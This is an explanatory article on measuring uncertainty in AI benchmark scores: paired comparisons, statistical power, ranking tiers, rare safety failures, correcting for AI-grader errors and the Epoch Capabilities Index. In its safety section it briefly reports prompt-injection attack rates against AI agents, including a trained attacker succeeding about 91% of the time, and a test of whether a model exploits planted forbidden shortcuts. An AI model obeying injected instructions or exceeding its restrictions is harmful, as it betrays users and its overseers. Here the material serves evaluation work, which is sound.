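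The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. When Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The company advises readers to be sceptical of leads of less than three points on agentic coding tests unless the evaluators have documented and matched their settings.

These measurements apply to particular versions of the tests. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, which allows eight hours for each task. Leading models now rarely or never run out of time.

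### Hierarchical models

An evaluator who deliberately varies the prompt or the scaffold can include its effect in the analysis. A *hierarchical model* does this by estimating the variation at several levels together. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a Bayesian version from AISI. It groups each AI model's results into domains, such as coding and reasoning, then into subdomains, items and repeated runs of each item.

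Their simplest example has one AI model and several domains. For domain j, with nⱼ items and a probability of success pⱼ, the statistical model is:

correct answersⱼ ~ Binomial(nⱼ, pⱼ)

log(pⱼ / (1 − pⱼ)) = dⱼ

dⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ)

The first line treats each item as a separate trial with some probability of success. The second converts that probability to log-odds, which suit a normal distribution because they can take any value. The third treats the domains as draws from a common distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The evaluator chooses starting assumptions for μ and σ, and a computer simulation finds the values that are plausible given the data. The evaluator can add more levels in the same way, with subdomains varying around their domain and items around their subdomain.

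The third line produces *partial pooling*, in which each group's estimate moves towards the average of the other groups, and groups with little data move furthest. For example, suppose a model scores 50% on a new 20-item coding test but averages 70% on other coding tests, and its true scores on such tests typically differ from that average by ten points. The new score has a standard error of 11.2 points, so its weight in the combined estimate is 10² / (10² + 11.2²) = 0.44. The combined estimate is about 61%, with a standard error of 7.5 points. With 2,000 items and the same score, the estimate would be about 50%.

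A *flat* analysis ignores these levels and either treats each group separately or combines all the answers as if they came from one group. Luettgau and colleagues compared flat and hierarchical analyses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The hierarchical model gave 47% for coding (95% credible interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

They argue that the flat error bars were misleadingly narrow, but they compare flat bars of one standard error with hierarchical 95% intervals, and a 95% interval is about twice as wide. The usual formula gives flat 95% intervals of 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning, which are almost identical to the hierarchical ones. With so much data in each domain, partial pooling made little difference.

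The overall score was very different. Because most of the items tested reasoning, combining all the answers gives 78%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 79%. The hierarchical estimate was midway between the two domain scores, and its interval included both. An equal average of the two scores would also be midway, at about 66%, but its usual interval of 64% to 67% would account only for the choice of items. The hierarchical interval also accounts for the choice of domains, which is appropriate if the score is meant to describe the model's ability in untested domains.

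Two domains give little information about how much domains vary, so the width of that interval depends heavily on the starting assumptions. Luettgau and colleagues initially assumed that σ was probably around 0.1 or less, but the coding and reasoning scores are 1.8 apart in log-odds. An evaluator who tried only two prompts or two scaffolds would have the same problem. If the evaluator tried only one, the data would contain no information about that source of variation.

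### Can an error bar mislead?

In *Unimaginative Uncertainty*, Recht (2026) objects to treating uncertainty as something an error bar can express. Recht is writing about economic and other forecasts, where the probability attached to an interval depends on "an unverifiable chain of modeling decisions". An interval cannot include doubts about the model that produced it, and Recht thinks forecasters can quantify only a few of the many sources of uncertainty. Recht writes that "a good engineer" would simply double the error bars.

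The criticism applies to benchmarks too. B scored 70%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 76%, but that interval allows only for different items and runs. A reader may wrongly conclude that B's true ability is almost certainly in that range. Doubling the interval to between 57% and 83% would cover the six-point effect that Anthropic found, but not the 34-point difference between scaffolds for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

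A partial error bar is still useful if its label names what it covers. It gives a lower bound on the uncertainty, which is often enough to reject a claim. If chance in the choice of items could easily explain A's lead over B, the lead is weak evidence that A is better, and doubts about the prompt or the machine weaken it further. A lead too large for chance to explain could still come from a better scaffold or a longer time limit. Anthropic makes the same distinction when it says that infrastructure effects "stack on top of" the binomial interval.

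Hardy and colleagues recommend first deciding what a score should generalise to, such as new tasks or new scaffolds, and then estimating the uncertainty for that claim. This answers part of Recht's objection because it makes the omissions visible. It doesn't help with sources of error nobody has thought of. For those, Recht prefers a "holistic reporting of uncertainty" that also prepares people for what to do if the forecast is wrong.

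## When is the gap between two models real?

Model A scored 73% and model B 70% on the same 200 items, each with a standard error of a little over three points. Those standard errors are a poor guide to whether A is really better, because they don't account for the shared items.

### Comparing item by item

Some items are hard for nearly every model. If a fresh set of 200 items happened to contain more of them, both scores would fall, and the gap would change much less than either score. A calculation that treats the scores as independent does not account for this and simply adds the two variances, which gives a standard error for the gap of √(3.14² + 3.24²) = 4.5 points.

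Miller recommends subtracting one model's result from the other's on each item, then finding the standard error of those differences. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same items. Subtracting one score from the other then cancels the shared difficulty, which lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance.

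Suppose the results for A and B break down like this:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 130 | 16 |
| **A wrong** | 10 | 44 |

The difference is +1 on the 16 items that only A solved, −1 on the 10 that only B solved, and 0 on the other 174. The gap is the average difference, 6/200, or 3 points. The variance of the differences is 26/200 − 0.03² = 0.129, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.129/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points. The covariance formula gives the same variance: 0.197 + 0.210 − 2 × 0.139 = 0.129.

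Pairing cuts the standard error by almost half without requiring more data, but the gap is still not statistically distinguishable from zero. Its 95% interval runs from about −2 to +8 points.

The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong results is McNemar's test. It uses only the items on which the models disagree, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) explains. If A and B were equally good, each of the 26 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss. Twenty-six tosses split 16 to 10, or more unevenly, about a third of the time. For the gap to be significant at the 5% level, the split would have to be at least 19 to 7, a lead of six points.

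### Repeated runs help more with gaps

Repeating a run does little to improve the precision of a single score when most of the variance comes from differences between items. Pairing removes much of that variance but not the randomness in each model's answers, which is separate for each model. This randomness makes up a larger share of the remaining variance.

Suppose 26% of each model's variance comes from inconsistent answers to the same item, as it does for the median model in Zhou and colleagues' study. Running each item five times would then reduce the standard error of the gap from 2.5 to 1.5 points. If the gap stayed at three points, its confidence interval would just exclude zero.

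Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once results are paired, the noise from inconsistent answers is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. For two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest gap that would count as significant is:

| Method | Smallest significant gap |
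|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the published scores. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a gap is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one score. For A and B, the rule gives about 3.2 points, which is somewhat too large.

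### Overlapping intervals

Even when two models' scores are independent, they can differ significantly while their confidence intervals overlap. Readers often mistakenly conclude from the overlap that the models are tied. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is enough for a direct test of the difference to be significant at the 5% level. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misinterpretations, gives the example of two 95% intervals, 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. They overlap, but a gap at least that large would arise only 3% of the time if the true values were equal.

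Pairing makes the overlap check even less reliable. Suppose model C gets 152 of the 200 items right (76%), including 16 that B misses, and B gets only four that C misses. C's interval is 70% to 82% and B's is 64% to 76%, so they overlap substantially. But the paired interval for the gap is about 2 to 10 points, so C is clearly ahead.

If two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between their scores is significant at the 5% level, provided the assumptions behind the intervals hold.

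A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. The interval of −2 to +8 for A and B is compatible with both a tie and a five-point lead for A. To claim that the models are practically equal, an evaluator would have to specify the largest gap that doesn't matter and show that the whole interval is within that limit.

### How many items does a comparison need?

The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. Researchers conventionally aim for 80%. For a paired comparison with one run per item, Miller's formula for the number of items reduces to

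n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here V is the variance of the item-by-item differences and δ is the true gap. The 1.96 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm when the models are equal, and the 0.84 gives 80% power.

For A and B, V is 0.129 and δ is 0.03, so n is about 1,130 items. Without pairing, the same comparison would need 3,554 items, according to Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design*. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items needed in either case.

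With 200 items, the paired test would detect a true three-point gap about 22% of the time. The *minimum detectable gap*, the smallest true gap the test would detect 80% of the time, is about seven points. The comparison of A and B therefore had little chance of settling whether the gap was real, and an evaluator could have calculated this beforehand from earlier results.

The benefit of pairing depends on how often the models agree. Sabr Research calculates that detecting the gap between scores of 80% and 82% takes 6,039 items without pairing. With pairing, it takes 4,904 if the models agree on 75% of items and 1,372 if they agree on 93%.

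For unpaired scores near 50%, where the noise is greatest, Sabr Research puts the minimum detectable gap at 15.2 points for HumanEval, 8.8 for the 500 items of SWE-bench Verified, and 1.7 for the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The HumanEval figure is higher than the 11 points in Wang's table because Wang's is the smallest *observed* gap that counts as significant. A true gap of 11 points would reach that threshold only about half the time, so the true gap must be larger to be detected reliably.

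Card and colleagues gave an early warning about this problem in language research when they examined GLUE, a group of language-understanding tests that researchers then used to claim progress. On one of these tests, MRPC, which has 1,725 items, a new model needed to lead the best existing one by about 1.6 points for the comparison to be well powered. Papers claiming a new record reported an average improvement of 0.6 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the past comparisons they collected would be expected to have adequate power.

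Low power also inflates the significant results. With 26 disagreements on 200 items, A's lead must be at least six points to be significant. If its true lead is three points, every significant result in its favour will show at least double that lead. If researchers publish only the significant results, the literature will overstate progress.

### Ranking many models

A leaderboard of nine models allows 36 pairwise comparisons. If all nine were equally good, separate tests at the 5% level would produce 1.8 false differences on average. *Holm's method* corrects for this by setting stricter thresholds for the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were zero. The method compares the smallest of the 36 p-values with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The chance of even one false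 difference is then at most 5%.

Chandrahas applied this correction to published MMLU scores for nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, including GPT-4o's 0.8-point deficit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three would have been significant if tested alone with the ordinary unpaired formula. Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test because item-level results were not public. A paired test might have separated more of the models.

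*Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes how to turn the results of pairwise tests into a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models shown to be better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse. If tests on ten models show that two are better than B and three are worse, B ranks from third to seventh.

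These guarantees assume that the evaluator looks at the results once, after a number of items chosen in advance. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked the rankings 200 times as results came in. Standard methods with a nominal error rate of 5% produced at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used. Their own method, which is designed for repeated checks, produced a false claim in 1.6% of runs. An evaluator who stops as soon as one model pulls ahead needs a method of this kind.

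Ranking also inflates the winner's score. The model in first place is likely to be both good and lucky, so its score on new items will tend to be lower. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated this "winner's curse" for 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, each a model together with its agent software. The study re-ranked the entries on bootstrap samples of the tasks and measured how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full set.

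The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimate was 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In the resampled rankings, the leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third-place entry 26.4%.

Such results support a *tier*, a group of models that the test can't reliably put in order. Xu and colleagues placed 13 entries in the top tier on SWE-bench Verified, and found more than one entry in the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks they studied. A tier gets larger when the evaluator wants more certainty. Xu and colleagues used 80% ranges of ranks, and with 95% ranges the top tier on SWE-bench Verified would have 24 entries.

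Models in the same tier may still differ. A test may be unable to separate the first model from the second, or the second from the third, yet still show that the first is better than the third.

### The MÖVE benchmark

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for choosing language models for the German public sector. Its developers tested 39 models and analysed how well the benchmark separates them. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each ranking of the 39 models has 38 pairs of neighbours.

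| Task | Range of scores | Median width of 95% interval | Neighbours separated | Models in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.46–0.78 | 0.015 | 7 of 38 (18.4%) | 1 |
| Question answering | 0.49–0.70 | 0.028 | 2 of 38 (5.3%) | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 0.33–0.67 | 0.037 | 1 of 38 (2.6%) | 7 |
| Overall | 0.43–0.70 | 0.016 | 6 of 38 (15.8%) | 10 |

Mistral Large 3 is the clear winner in summarisation. In question answering, 16 models could plausibly be the best, so a public authority could reasonably choose among them by energy use or transparency instead. The benchmark can still distinguish strong models from weak ones on every task, because the intervals are narrow compared with the full range of scores.

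Dalerci and colleagues count two models as separate only if their intervals don't overlap. This rule is conservative, and paired tests would probably separate more models.

The tiers also depend on how the benchmark combines its datasets. MÖVE gives each dataset equal weight, so a set with 40 items counts as much as one with more than 800. Weighting by size would make the measurement more precise and shrink the top tier from 16 models to four for question answering, and from seven to one for topic extraction. Dalerci and colleagues kept the equal weights because their smaller datasets are the ones built from German administrative material, which is more relevant to their users.

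### What the models must have in common

Pairing is valid only if both models were tested on the same items, with the same harness and grader. It also requires each model's result on every item, which many developers don't publish. An analyst who has only the average scores, or scores from different random samples of the items, has to use the larger unpaired standard error.

Neither formula corrects for differences in test conditions. Chandrahas analysed MMLU scores from a table that did not show whether one team had run all nine models in the same way or had copied some scores from other developers' reports.

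Pairing can make this problem worse. Suppose A and B are equally good, but A's containers had no memory limit and B's had a strict one, a difference that changed scores by six points in Anthropic's experiment on Terminal-Bench. A six-point gap is only 1.3 unpaired standard errors, which a careful reader would dismiss as noise, but it is 2.4 paired standard errors, which looks like a real difference in ability. If B was tested in March and A in September under changed conditions, the simplest remedy is to run B again under the September conditions and compare its new results with A's item by item.

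## How certain is a safety score when failures are rare?

Models A and B each got dozens of items wrong, but in a safety test, a leading model may fail once in several hundred attempts, or not at all. The usual error bar is unreliable at such scores, and the grader's mistakes can outnumber the model's real failures.

### Scores near 100%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports many safety rates with error bars. One test uses 300 harmful requests about elections. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly 99.67% of the time (± 0.66%), which corresponds to one harmful response. The interval runs from 99.01% to 100.33%, although a rate can't exceed 100%. Four other Claude models scored 100%, with no error bars in the table.

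Both oddities are typical of the normal approximation. The Wilson interval, which avoids them, runs from 98.1% to 99.9% for one failure in 300, and from 98.7% to 100% for no failures. The perfect scores are therefore uncertain by more than a percentage point, and a single failure is very weak evidence that Mythos 5.1 is worse than the others.

Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the normal approximation for small tests, but it can also be unreliable for large ones when failures are rare, because its accuracy then depends more on the expected number of failures than on the number of items. If a model's true failure rate is one in 300, a 300-item test has a 37% chance of recording no failures, and the normal-approximation 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. The figures are almost the same for a 30,000-item test and a failure rate of one in 30,000.

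### The rule of three

When a test finds no failures, the useful question is how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 300 trials:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, a test with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The bound is one-sided because the failure rate can't be below zero.

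For other test sizes, taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

A failure rate of 1% would produce 10,000 harmful responses in a million requests of the same kind. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials without a failure can't rule out 1%. Lowering the upper bound from 1% to 0.01%, or 100 failures per million requests, would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

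The bound applies only to requests of the same kind as those in the election test, which are all harmful. If one use in a thousand is such a request, a million uses include 1,000 of them, and the bound allows about ten failures.

The trials also have to be independent. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a test of *prompt injection*, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. The test had 129 browsing scenarios, with ten attempts at each. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, and the company reported a rate of 0% without a bound. Treating the 1,290 attempts as independent would give an upper bound of 0.23% on the attack success rate.

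But the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. With the safeguards off and the model's reasoning mode on, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and all of these successes, about 48, came from just 11 scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, the successes would have been spread over about 40 scenarios. For a claim about new scenarios, it is safer to count each scenario as one trial, which raises the bound to 3/129, or 2.3%.

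### Inputs unlike those in the test

The bound assumes that future inputs resemble a random sample of the tested ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model never attacked forbidden shortcuts that the company had planted around very difficult hacking problems. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't establish that the model would respect every restriction in real use, because the test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

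A safety test can also make a model look worse than it is in normal use. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from conversations that earlier models handled badly, and says the error rates don't represent average traffic.

Attackers cause a more serious mismatch because they look for inputs that work. Anthropic's September card reports two prompt-injection tests of coding agents on the same 40 scenarios. Claude Opus 5, with reasoning on and without the extra safeguards against prompt injection, gave in to 2.7% of attempts by an automated attacker. The figure was 90.9% against a stronger attacker, which the testing company Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic considers the second test far more permissive than real conditions, since the attacker had practised on the same scenarios. Still, a confidence interval around 2.7% would not have indicated that a result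 near 91% was possible.

Attackers can also try more than once. In another prompt-injection test, Fable 5.1's estimated failure rate was 0.1% for a single attempt and 1.0% for 15 attempts. A report that gives a rate per attempt therefore also needs to state how many attempts an attacker could make.

### When the grader makes mistakes

All these calculations assume that the grader is right. Large-scale safety evaluation depends almost entirely on AI graders, according to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), and they make two kinds of mistake. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of truly harmful responses that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it passes. The observed failure rate combines correct flags and false alarms:

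observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI graders. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98, and flags 3.0% of a model's responses. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or 1.1%.

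The true rate is barely a third of the observed one because harmless responses are so common. Even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when it applies to nearly every response. The effect of replacing the grader with a version whose specificity is 0.99 is easiest to see in counts. Out of 10,000 responses, of which 114 are harmful, the two versions would on average flag:

| | Specificity 0.98 | Specificity 0.99 |
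|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 102 | 102 |
| Harmless responses | 198 | 99 |
| Total | 300 (3.0%) | 201 (2.0%) |

The observed failure rate falls by a third even though the model has not changed. A reader who sees only the two totals might credit the developer with a substantial safety improvement.

False alarms outnumber missed failures only when failures are rare. With the first grader, the two cancel out at a true failure rate of 16.7%. Above that rate, the grader misses more failures than it falsely reports, so the observed failure rate is too low.

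A grader with a specificity of 0.98 would also give a perfectly safe model an observed failure rate of about 2%, however long the test. On the election test, that would mean about six false alarms in 300 responses. The grader used there must have had a higher specificity, since it flagged at most one response per model.

A perfect score doesn't show that the grader is sensitive, because a grader that never flagged anything would also produce one. If a grader flags none of 300 responses, the 1% upper bound applies to the rate of flags. Dividing it by the grader's sensitivity gives an upper bound on the rate of harmful responses, which is 1.1% for a sensitivity of 0.90 and 2% for a sensitivity of 0.50.

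### Uncertainty about the grader

Evaluators estimate sensitivity and specificity from a validation sample, a set of responses that people have labelled as harmful or harmless and the grader has also marked. These estimates have standard errors of their own. Lee and colleagues include them in the standard error of the corrected rate:

SE² = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁ ] / (a + b − 1)²

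Here r is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The grader marked n responses in the test, and the validation sample contains m₀ harmless responses and m₁ harmful ones.

Suppose the 3.0% came from 10,000 responses, and the validation sample had 500 harmless responses and 100 harmful ones. If the evaluator treated the grader's error rates as known exactly, the standard error would be 0.19 points and the 95% interval would be 0.8% to 1.5%. The full formula gives a standard error of 0.73 points and an interval of 0% to 2.6%, with negative values cut off.

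Uncertainty about the specificity accounts for 93% of the variance. The specificity estimate is based on about ten false alarms among the 500 harmless responses. Grading a million more of the model's responses would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.70 points. The evaluator needs more labelled harmless responses. An approximate rule from Lee and colleagues for dividing the labels gives about 14 harmless responses for every harmful one in this example.

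This formula relies on the normal approximation, so Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to the counts before using it. The adjusted interval is 0% to 2.4%. In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels, the adjusted intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the uncorrected score almost always missed it.

Human labels are sometimes more useful for scoring test responses directly than for validating an AI grader. Lee and colleagues show that an AI grader improves precision most when the true rate is near 50%. Even if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99, human labels on a random sample of responses give a more precise estimate when the true rate is below about 1%. In the example, 600 such labels would give a standard error of 0.43 points, compared with 0.73 points if they were used to validate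 the grader.

Checking the flagged responses would be better still. If people reviewed all 300 flags and confirmed 102, the specificity would no longer matter. The evaluator would divide 102 by the sensitivity to allow for missed failures, and the estimated failure rate would again be 1.1%, with a standard error of only 0.12 percentage points. This would take 300 labels, plus the 100 harmful responses already used to estimate the sensitivity. Like the other methods, it assumes that the human verdicts are correct.

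The correction also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new responses as on the validation sample. Failures can be rarer among the new responses than in that sample, as Lee and colleagues point out, but harmful responses must be equally easy to recognise in both.

This assumption can fail when the model under test changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a grader's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one no better than chance. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying the grader's error rates from one model's answers to both models could show the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The correction divides by this same quality measure, so a mismatch has a larger effect when the grader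 is poor.

A new model can easily fail in a new way. On Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 scored 94.7% without a system prompt and Opus 5 scored 96.3%. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic grades strictly, so it flagged many of these responses even though they discouraged drug use. Under a narrower definition of harm, those flags would be false alarms, and the grader would have a lower specificity for Fable 5.1 than for Opus 5.

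### A new version of the grader

An evaluator who upgrades the grader has to validate it again. Suppose the upgrade raises the specificity from 0.98 to 0.99 and the observed rate falls to 2.0%, while the true rate stays at 1.1%. If the evaluator keeps using the old correction, the corrected rate will be about 0.01%, which is further from the true rate than the uncorrected 2.0% is.

Many graders are commercial models, which their providers sometimes update without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled responses as anchors and regularly re-marking them with the current grader. The anchors never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the grader. When Li replaced one Gemini grader with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. It identified the cause in 110 of 120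 runs when Li instead made the grader's instructions stricter.

Li's method also allows for repeated checking. An ordinary significance test, run after every new result, raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Small changes in specificity are harder to detect. With 500 harmless anchors, the old grader in the example would wrongly flag about ten and the new one about five. Even if all five changes went in the same direction, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.06, which is not significant at the 5% level. Yet this change in specificity reduces the observed failure rate by a third.

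Anchors also can't reveal every loss of accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that an unchanged grader can agree less with people when the cases it grades change. A new safety policy may also have less effect than its writers intended. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* finds that 13 graders largely keep applying their existing standard of safety even when instructed to apply a different one.

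To compare models fairly, evaluators need to score them all with the same grader version. When Anthropic upgraded a grader in one of its cybersecurity tests, it also changed the tasks and reran the test on three earlier models. If only the grader has changed, evaluators can regrade stored responses instead of rerunning the models. OpenAI warns that its graders, policies and datasets change over time, so scores in earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest scores.

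### Comparing a score with a threshold

Suppose a developer will release a model only if it responds harmfully to fewer than 1% of harmful requests. If the developer compares the observed rate with this threshold, a model that fails too often is more likely to pass a small test than a large one. A model with a true failure rate of 3% has a 54% chance of having no failures on a 20-item test, and so passing. On a 300-item test, its chance of passing is less than 1%.

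Comparing the upper bound with the threshold removes this advantage. If the true rate is 1% or more, the model has at most a 5% chance of passing, whatever the size of the test. The number of trials needed to bring the one-sided 95% bound below 1% depends on how many failures occur:

| Failures | Trials needed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
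| 4 | 913 | 0.44% |

One failure in 300 would not be enough. The observed rate would be 0.33%, but the upper bound would be 1.6%.

Under this rule, a safe model is more likely to miss the threshold in a small test than in a large one. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials, and one failure is enough to miss the threshold. With 1,000 trials, the rule allows four failures, and the same model would pass more than 99% of the time. As with rankings, the developer has to choose the number of trials in advance.

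The bound should include uncertainty about the grader. If the threshold were 2%, the model in the grader example would fail on its uncorrected rate of 3.0% and pass on its corrected rate of 1.1%. But the corrected interval extends to 2.6%, so the evidence doesn't establish that the model meets the threshold. If people checked the 300 flags, the upper end would fall to 1.4% and the model would pass.

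An evaluator can show that a failure rate or a dangerous ability is below a threshold only if the upper bound is below it, and that the threshold has been crossed only if the lower bound is above it. When the threshold lies between the two bounds, the test supports neither claim, and the developer needs a policy for that case.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 had crossed a threshold for running deceptive influence campaigns with little human help. A version of the model with reduced safety training scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two simulated campaigns, within the range Anthropic associates with the threshold. The company called the result "inconclusive" because the scores were near the test's maximum and an AI model simulated the targets. It decided that the model had not conclusively crossed the threshold, and said it was strengthening its safeguards while it developed a better test.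 If the rule had required proof that the model was below the threshold, the model would have failed on the same evidence. Running the same simulation more times would not settle the question, because it would not show how real people respond.

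## How uncertain is a model's place on a combined capability scale?

Models of different generations often have no useful test in common, because questions that separated the models of 2023 are too easy for those of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts them on one scale using models that took both the older and the newer tests. The error bar is more complicated than for a score from a single test, because a model's place on the scale depends on estimates of how hard each benchmark is.

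### Item response theory

Educational testers developed item response theory to compare students who had taken different exams. The ECI uses it to compare AI models, treating each benchmark as a single test item. It includes 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

The score that a model should get on a benchmark follows a *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

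expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The slope controls how fast the score rises as capability passes that point.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

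| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models much better than WeirdML near an ECI score of 145, but WeirdML separates them better at higher scores. By the formula, a model at 170 should score about 99.4% on ARC-AGI and 88% on WeirdML. Another five ECI points would add only 0.4 percentage points to its ARC-AGI score but 3.7 to its WeirdML score.

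Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so the fit estimates them along with the capabilities. Suppose benchmarks P and Q both have a slope of 0.2, and one model scores 80% on P and 20% on Q. The formula puts that model 6.9 points above P's difficulty and 6.9 points below Q's, so Q is 13.9 points harder than P. If a second model was tested only on Q and scored 50%, its capability equals Q's difficulty, which is 13.9 points above P's, so its expected score on P is 94%.

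That conclusion relies entirely on the first model. If that model did unusually badly on Q, the fit would make Q look too hard and the second model too capable. The real index has many such overlaps, but it is far from having a score for every model on every benchmark. An early version that Epoch AI described had 1,123 evaluations of 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

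### Why saturation costs precision

A benchmark is *saturated* when leading models score close to 100% on it. Near 100% or 0%, large differences in capability produce tiny differences in score.

It helps to think of the benchmark as a sensor that is sensitive only over a certain range. One extra ECI point raises the expected score by α × p(1 − p), where p is the expected score as a fraction. Dividing the noise in the score by that sensitivity gives the uncertainty in ECI:

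standard error in ECI ≈ noise / (α × p(1 − p))

An illustration using Epoch's public code applies this to Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of mathematics problems. A score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4. Those figures imply a slope of about 0.2 and noise of about 3.8 percentage points. One ECI point corresponds to about five percentage points of score at 50% but only one at 95%, so the same noise spans five times as many ECI points at the higher score.

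The illustration treats the slope and difficulty as known exactly, which understates the uncertainty. It also assumes the same noise at every score, although scores scatter less near the ends of the curve. If the noise shrinks there as Epoch's current method assumes, the uncertainty at 95% is about 1.7 points instead of 4.

When a model has results on several benchmarks, its place on the scale doesn't depend on any single one, and the benchmarks near its own level do the most to determine it. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that puts all benchmarks on a common range.

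### The Bayesian method

Until autumn 2026, the index was calculated from a single best fit, and its intervals came from refitting on bootstrap samples. Epoch AI used 500 such samples in its September 2026 analysis. On November 4, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry announced a Bayesian replacement. The summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives two reasons: "better-justified uncertainty estimates" and direct comparisons between models.

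The new method starts with prior assumptions about every capability, difficulty and slope, which are wide and flat for capability and difficulty. The fit partially pools the slopes, as Luettgau and colleagues do with results from different domains. A simulation then draws thousands of complete sets of values that are plausible given the scores. Epoch AI publishes each model's average over these draws and a 90% credible interval, from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

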